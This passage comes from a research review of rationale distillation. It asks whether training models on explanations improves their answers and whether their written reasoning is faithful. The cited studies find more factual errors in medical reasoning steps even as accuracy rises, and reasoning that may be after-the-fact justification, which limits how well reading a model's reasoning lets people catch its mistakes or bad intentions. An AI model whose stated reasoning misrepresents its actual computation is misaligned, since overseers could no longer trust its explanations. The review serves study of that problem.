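Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, tested this at Amazon with a seven-billion-parameter model that rated how natural a conversation sounded. Training on real explanations as well as ratings reduced the mean squared error on a set of expert-rated conversations from 0.0175 to 0.0117. They then replaced each explanation with random words. Random dictionary words helped little, and on several datasets the model did the same as or slightly worse than with ratings alone.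 Words drawn at random from other conversations' explanations helped consistently, but less than the real explanations.

The closest test to the 2024 experiments is from October 2026. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts as safe or unsafe and then write a one-sentence reason. The teacher, an eight-billion-parameter model, was given the correct label before it wrote each reason, as Mistral was in the 2024 paper. All six authors list their affiliation as Fiddler AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems.

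They trained on 29,095 prompts and tested three substitutes for the reason. One was a fixed sentence about as long as an average reason. The other two were real reasons the teacher had written for a different prompt, which could be any prompt in one case and had to have the same label in the other. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of safe and unsafe prompts that the model labels correctly, so guessing scores 50. Each score is averaged over several random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model wrongly called unsafe.

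| Text after the label | Seeds | Score | Gain kept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 78.7 (2.0) | 0% | 66.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 15 | 78.2 (3.8) | none | 58.1% |
| Reason for any other prompt | 15 | 80.3 (2.0) | 42% | 44.3% |
| Reason for another prompt with the same label | 14 | 81.1 (0.9) | 60% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 9 | 82.7 (1.3) | 100% | 29.1% |

Adding the fixed sentence after the answer, the missing control for filler in that position, doesn't help. The model learned the sentence within a few hundred of the 1,818 training steps, after which it added almost nothing to the loss.

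The prompt's own reason beats a borrowed one with the same label by 1.6 points, about three standard errors, so content specific to the prompt seems to matter. The 0.8-point difference between the two kinds of borrowed reason could easily be chance.

It's surprising that a reason borrowed from any other prompt helps at all, because it contains no information about the prompt it follows. Models trained on such reasons didn't learn to explain anything. They wrote stock sentences, about one distinct sentence for every 100 prompts, and usually used the same sentence for safe and unsafe prompts. Alderete and colleagues point out that borrowed reasons stay unpredictable, so they keep adding to the loss until the end of training. It isn't clear exactly how that would improve the labels.

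The advantage of training with reasons may not need much explaining, because the baseline was poorly tuned. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Halving it raised the score of the model trained on labels alone from 78.7 to 80.4, which cut the advantage of the prompt's own reason from 4.0 points to 2.3. Against 80.4, reasons for any other prompt have no advantage, and same-label reasons lead by only 0.7 points. The models trained with reasons might also have improved at the lower rate, but the authors didn't retrain them.

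There are other reasons for caution. The authors ran the substitutes on a later version of their software, and calculate that a shift of less than half a point between versions could change how to interpret each substitute's result. They also tested the substitutes only with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they trained all the weights, the prompt's own reason added just 1.3 points, which they don't treat as a reliable difference.

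Unrelated text can also hurt the model's performance. The small video model in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* scored 30.34% on questions about film clips before training, and 38.34% after training on 900 examples with real rationales placed after the answers. The model scored 28.00% when unrelated text of similar length replaced the rationales. The fairest baseline is training on the same 900 examples without rationales, which gave 36.34%. Compared with that baseline, real rationales added 2 percentage points and unrelated text took away more than 8.

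This doesn't necessarily contradict the safety experiment. Randomly generated text is less like a real rationale than a borrowed one is, and a model trained on only 900 examples has less opportunity to learn to ignore the random text.

### Which explanations are left

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, cite the 2024 shuffling result as "suggesting that format signal alone can drive improvement". This is a misreading. A shuffled rationale still contains all the words of the original, so the result can't separate the format from the content. The Word2Vec lists and the fixed sentence do separate them, since both put text after the answer that carries no information about the question beyond the answer itself, and neither helped. (Singh and colleagues also count the 2024 paper among studies whose teachers didn't see the correct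 answer, when in fact Mistral did.)

Those two controls are also evidence against the idea that the student benefits from a longer target or from words that resemble the answer. Written reasoning and extra computation before the answer can't explain the gain when the answer comes before the rationale.

The best-supported explanation is that the rationale's words are extra supervision that teaches the student what is relevant about a question. This fits the shuffling results, the success of the top 15 tokens, and the finding that a prompt's own rationale works better than one taken from another prompt.

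Some of the gain may instead be regularization, meaning that the extra text keeps the student from fitting the training answers too closely. Shah and colleagues favor this explanation for why borrowed words help. If they're right, Wadhwa and colleagues go too far in attributing the improvement "solely" to the presence of key tokens. But the evidence from the safety classifier is shaky until someone repeats the experiment with a better learning rate, and the video result suggests otherwise.

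Chen and colleagues' proposal that answer-first training gives more weight to hard examples is also still open. Alderete and colleagues note that their substitutes don't test it.

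## What do the results imply about whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful?

The results imply little directly about faithfulness. Wadhwa and colleagues measured whether rationales improve a student model's answers, but didn't test whether the rationales accurately describe how the student reaches them. Still, the results undercut one reason for trusting a model's explanations, which is that the model became more accurate when it was trained to produce them.

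### What the 2024 experiments test

A rationale is faithful if it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is a stronger claim than two others it is easily confused with: that training on rationales makes a student more accurate, and that the student's answer depends on the rationale it writes.

| Claim | Answer-first students | Rationale-first students |
|---|---|---|
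| Training on rationales improves the answers | Yes, by 8.3 points on average | Yes, by 5.0 points on average |
| The answer depends on the rationale the student writes | No, because the answer comes first | Probably, but no direct test |
| The rationale describes how the student got its answer | No test | No test |

Whether a student's answer depends on its rationale does not determine whether the rationale is faithful. The student could answer first and then accurately describe how it got there, so the description would have no influence on the answer. It could also write a rationale that determines its answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation, for example by copying the letter in "The answer is B because".

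The "probably" in the table comes mainly from the shuffling experiment, where rationale-first students fell to about the level of guessing, which suggests that their answers depend on the text that precedes them. But Wallace and his coauthors retrained each student on the shuffled text, so the students that did badly were different models from those trained on intact rationales. To find out whether a particular student uses its rationale, you would have to change the rationale while that student is answering and see whether the answer changes. The integrated-gradients scores come closer to this because they were computed on a trained student, but they were used only to choose words for the next round of training.

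There are also reasons not to expect faithful rationales in this set-up. Mistral wrote each one to justify an answer it already had, so the text doesn't show how Mistral would have found the answer, let alone how GPT-2 does. Answer-first students trained on scrambled rationales were also nearly as accurate as those trained on readable ones, so a student's accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the explanation it gives after its answer.

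Wadhwa and colleagues write that they "have not fully characterized the mechanism" by which rationales help. Their stated limitations cover the data, the annotation task and the quality of the rationales, but not faithfulness. They think better rationales could change their conclusions but probably wouldn't. Their only remark on faithfulness is in a statement of intended use, where they write that "rationales make the model more interpretable than a blackbox classifier" but that fully explaining its behavior may still be difficult. The experiments don't test whether rationales make the model more interpretable, and the scrambling result is a reason to doubt that they do.

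### An earlier dispute about attention weights

Wallace had worked on a similar problem before. Attention weights are numbers inside a model that set how much it draws on each word of its input, and researchers often displayed them as an explanation of the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether they deserve that use. (A footnote admits that one of the two authors had himself presented attention this way.)

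Jain and Wallace worked mostly with recurrent networks, the standard language models before today's designs. They reasoned that if attention weights were a faithful explanation, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held consistently. The weights' average correlation with gradient-based measures of importance was below 0.5 on every dataset. For one negative movie review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01. They warned against building "just-so stories" on such weights.

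The 2024 experiments that shuffled rationales resemble this one, but they changed the training data. Jain and Wallace altered only the weights inside a trained model, so they tested the explanation of a prediction that model had made.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter challenged the attention result, arguing that the weights can't be altered in isolation because a model doesn't assign them arbitrarily and detaching them degrades the model. In a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) concluded that attention can be a faithful explanation in some recurrent networks under certain conditions, and agreed that faithfulness and plausibility need separate evaluation. Separate evaluation is even more important for written rationales, because a language model learns to make them plausible whether or not they are faithful.

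### Can training make a rationale faithful?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *SCOTT* that the order of rationale and answer matters for faithfulness. They rejected both answer-first training and Hsieh and colleagues' approach of treating the rationale as a separate task. In both cases the rationale has no effect on the answer, so its faithfulness is "not guaranteed in the first place".

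A rationale that a decoder-only student writes after its answer can still be faithful, because the student can draw on the internal states it computed on the way to that answer. But training doesn't guarantee this, since it rewards the student only for reproducing the teacher's words, not for describing its own computation accurately.

Wang and colleagues also saw that putting the rationale first isn't enough. The student can learn a shortcut from the question to the answer and ignore the rationale in between. To discourage this, they had the teacher write a second rationale *r′* in support of a wrong answer *a′*, then gave the student the question *q* with this misleading rationale and trained it to give the wrong answer:

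$$L_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_i \log P(a'_i \mid q, r', a'_{<i})$$

In the counterfactual examples, the same question has different answers depending on the rationale, so the student can't rely on the question alone. Training combined a loss on these examples with the ordinary rationale-first loss, and a keyword marked which kind of example the student was seeing. The keyword leaves a possible loophole, because a student could learn to follow its rationale only when it sees the counterfactual keyword.

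The experiments used three-billion-parameter students on four question-answering datasets, with five random seeds each. The extra training made the rationales better predictors of the students' answers, while the students' accuracy stayed about the same. The score measures how much better a separate model guesses the student's answer when it sees the rationale as well as the question. It therefore measures consistency between the rationale and the answer. A rationale that opens with "The answer is B" could score very well without revealing anything about how the student chose B.

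So training can make a student rely more on what it writes, and Wang and colleagues found no large drop in accuracy. This reliance doesn't establish whether the text describes the student's computation.

### Reasoning that helps without being about the problem

The 2024 rationales were a sentence or two long, but perhaps longer reasoning has to make sense, because each step builds on the last. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this with mazes, where a program can check every step.

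They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before giving the path, a model wrote a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists each square the algorithm considers or finishes with, its distance from the start, and its estimated distance to the goal. For a second set of models, they swapped the traces between mazes, so each training example had a well-formed trace from a different maze. Each model trained on 500,000 examples.

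The table shows the percentage of new mazes that each model solved, when tested on the kind of maze it had trained on.

| Training text | Mazes without loops | Mazes that can have loops |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | – |
| Correct traces, then solutions | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| Traces from other mazes, then solutions | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces did better than those trained on correct ones, even though none of the traces the swapped-trace models wrote was valid for the maze being solved. Without any trace, the model solved only one maze in ten. In this experiment, writing a trace before answering was close to essential, but the trace didn't have to be about the problem.

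It isn't clear what the swapped traces contribute. The extra computation may help, but in the 2024 experiments placeholder tokens never did better than real rationales. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they mixed swapped and correct traces in a smaller training set, a small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%.

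A swapped trace is irrelevant to the question but well formed, so a model can still learn from it how to write a trace and when to stop. This adds to the suspicion that the scrambled form, rather than the lack of a coherent argument, caused the 2024 collapse of the student models trained to write shuffled rationales before their answers.

Valmeekam and colleagues also stress that correct solutions can come with invalid traces. This was rare for the model trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes, where 97.7% of correct solutions had a valid trace. It was more common on harder problems. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, 87.9% of correct solutions had a valid trace on mazes of familiar difficulty, compared with 51.8% on the hardest. Reinforcement learning could also make valid traces less common. On mazes that can have loops, it raised the correct-trace model's accuracy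 from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These are small models trained only on mazes. The authors report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, but natural-language reasoning may still work differently. Even a perfectly valid trace wouldn't prove that a model was running A\* internally.

### Better answers with more false statements

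In medicine, people may read the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) distilled DeepSeek-V3.2 into Qwen3-8B using questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The student model reasoned before answering, and another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged whether each step of that reasoning contained a factual error. Kimi-K2.6 received the question, the correct answer and one step at a time, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence.

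| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Same, where both versions answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |

The exact error rates depend on the judge, but the increase doesn't seem to be an artifact. Two clinical experts, who didn't know which model wrote each step, each labeled 450 steps and found a rise of about 13 percentage points. The teacher's own steps had far fewer errors, so the student wasn't just repeating the teacher's mistakes.

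Part of the damage came from showing the teacher the answer. The teacher saw it for only 4.3% of the training traces, where it hadn't produced enough correct ones unaided. On a 500-question subset, retraining without those traces cut the increase in errors from 16.0 points to 11.8. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that reasoning generated with the answer given harms student models.

The improvement in the majority vote helps explain how answers can improve without a matching improvement in reasoning. Distillation changed the vote from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the right answer was already the original model's second most common choice. A modest shift in probability between options was enough to correct those votes, and that shift didn't require the student to get the medicine right at each step.

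Jiang and colleagues found evidence against the idea that distillation makes a model more likely to choose its answer first and rationalize afterward. They cut off each model's reasoning at successive points and measured the probability of the answer it would eventually give. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.75 for the original model and 0.64 for the distilled one. The distilled model also settled on its answer slightly later, after an average of 1.69 steps compared with 1.35 for the original.

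The authors go further and say it rules out the simple account in which the reasoning is only decoration. That seems too strong. A probability of 0.64 is high for a question with four options, and the student's chains have about seven steps, so on average the student has settled on an answer before most of them. Much of the later text could still be justification for that answer.

The audit is limited as evidence on faithfulness, as the authors acknowledge. A false step could faithfully record a faulty computation, and a true step could be irrelevant to the answer. Errors also didn't rise on a set of short science questions, and distillation improved both the answers and the reasoning of Mistral-7B, a student model that started out much weaker.

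### When the answer follows the text

The maze and medical results are reasons not to treat a good answer as proof that the reasoning is sound, but they don't show that the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran the kind of test that the 2024 paper lacks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with several steps of reasoning, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model then gave a wrong answer, they counted the error as having spread.

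The experiments used grade-school math (GSM8K), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows how often the error spread.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed the corrupted text more often on the sets where it was less accurate. The kind of corruption doesn't explain this, because changing numbers in the reasoning misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The rate also varied among the exam subjects, which share a format, from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for "global facts".

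The 44% figure for BIG-Bench Hard, which comes from automatic labels, is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample by hand and got 24%. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the trend remains but is less steep.

The DeepSeek model is the most relevant to distillation because DeepSeek made it by training a smaller model on R1's written reasoning. It followed corrupted steps much less often than the other two. Jia and Mu attribute this to its tendency to check its own work, which they trace to reinforcement learning. It's hard to compare the models exactly, since for the DeepSeek model they kept only the longer chains, and its rates of following corrupted steps don't rise steadily with difficulty.

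In Jia and Mu's results, how much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on how difficult the questions are for that model. The answer-only students in the 2024 paper averaged about 65%, between Gemma's scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. If the same trend held for the rationale-first students, they could well have relied on their rationales quite often, even though none of the questions needs a long derivation. We could only find out by running a test like Jia and Mu's on those students.

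This matters to anyone who hopes to catch a model's mistakes or bad intentions by reading its reasoning. On easy questions the answer may not depend on the text at all. Reading the text is more useful on hard questions, where the answer does depend on it, but an error can reach the answer before anyone intervenes. Even on hard questions, the experiment shows only that the text influences the answer. As Jia and Mu point out, it doesn't test whether the text reflects the computation that produced it.

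### Looking at the computation

A student model's rationale that sounds like careful reasoning may only show that its teacher wrote that way. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, including Wallace, tried to identify which of five models had taught a GPT-2 student from the student's writing alone. Comparing the words directly helped little, but short sequences of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and two nouns, worked better. A simple classifier based on these sequences identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, against 20% for guessing. Students evidently pick up their teacher's sentence patterns.

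Testing faithfulness requires some independent knowledge of what the model computes. The Northeastern group has since moved in that direction with *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025), which trained students to match parts of the teacher's internal computation as well as its outputs. The method starts from circuits, small sets of a model's components that earlier research had linked to a particular skill. It pairs teacher and student components whose removal affects performance similarly, then adds a loss term that rewards similar representations of the inputs in paired components.

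On a task of tracking which object is in which box, a three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72% before training, 78% after ordinary distillation and 82% after circuit distillation. The teacher scored 85%. Pairing the components at random lowered the student's score to 63%, so the gain depended on how they were matched. The gain was smaller on a second task, about what characters in a story believe. Circuit distillation needs access to the teacher's internals, a circuit that someone has already identified, and a student that has a weak version of the skill. Few kinds of reasoning meet those conditions yet.

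Differences of this kind also may not show up in the task score. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, found that training a student on both its teacher's reasoning and where the teacher attends made some of the student's decisions easier to trace to a few components, with no detectable change in accuracy.

Circuit distillation doesn't measure faithfulness either, because its students give short answers and write no rationales. But if researchers know which circuit produces an answer, they could in principle have the student explain that answer and compare the explanation with what the circuit does.
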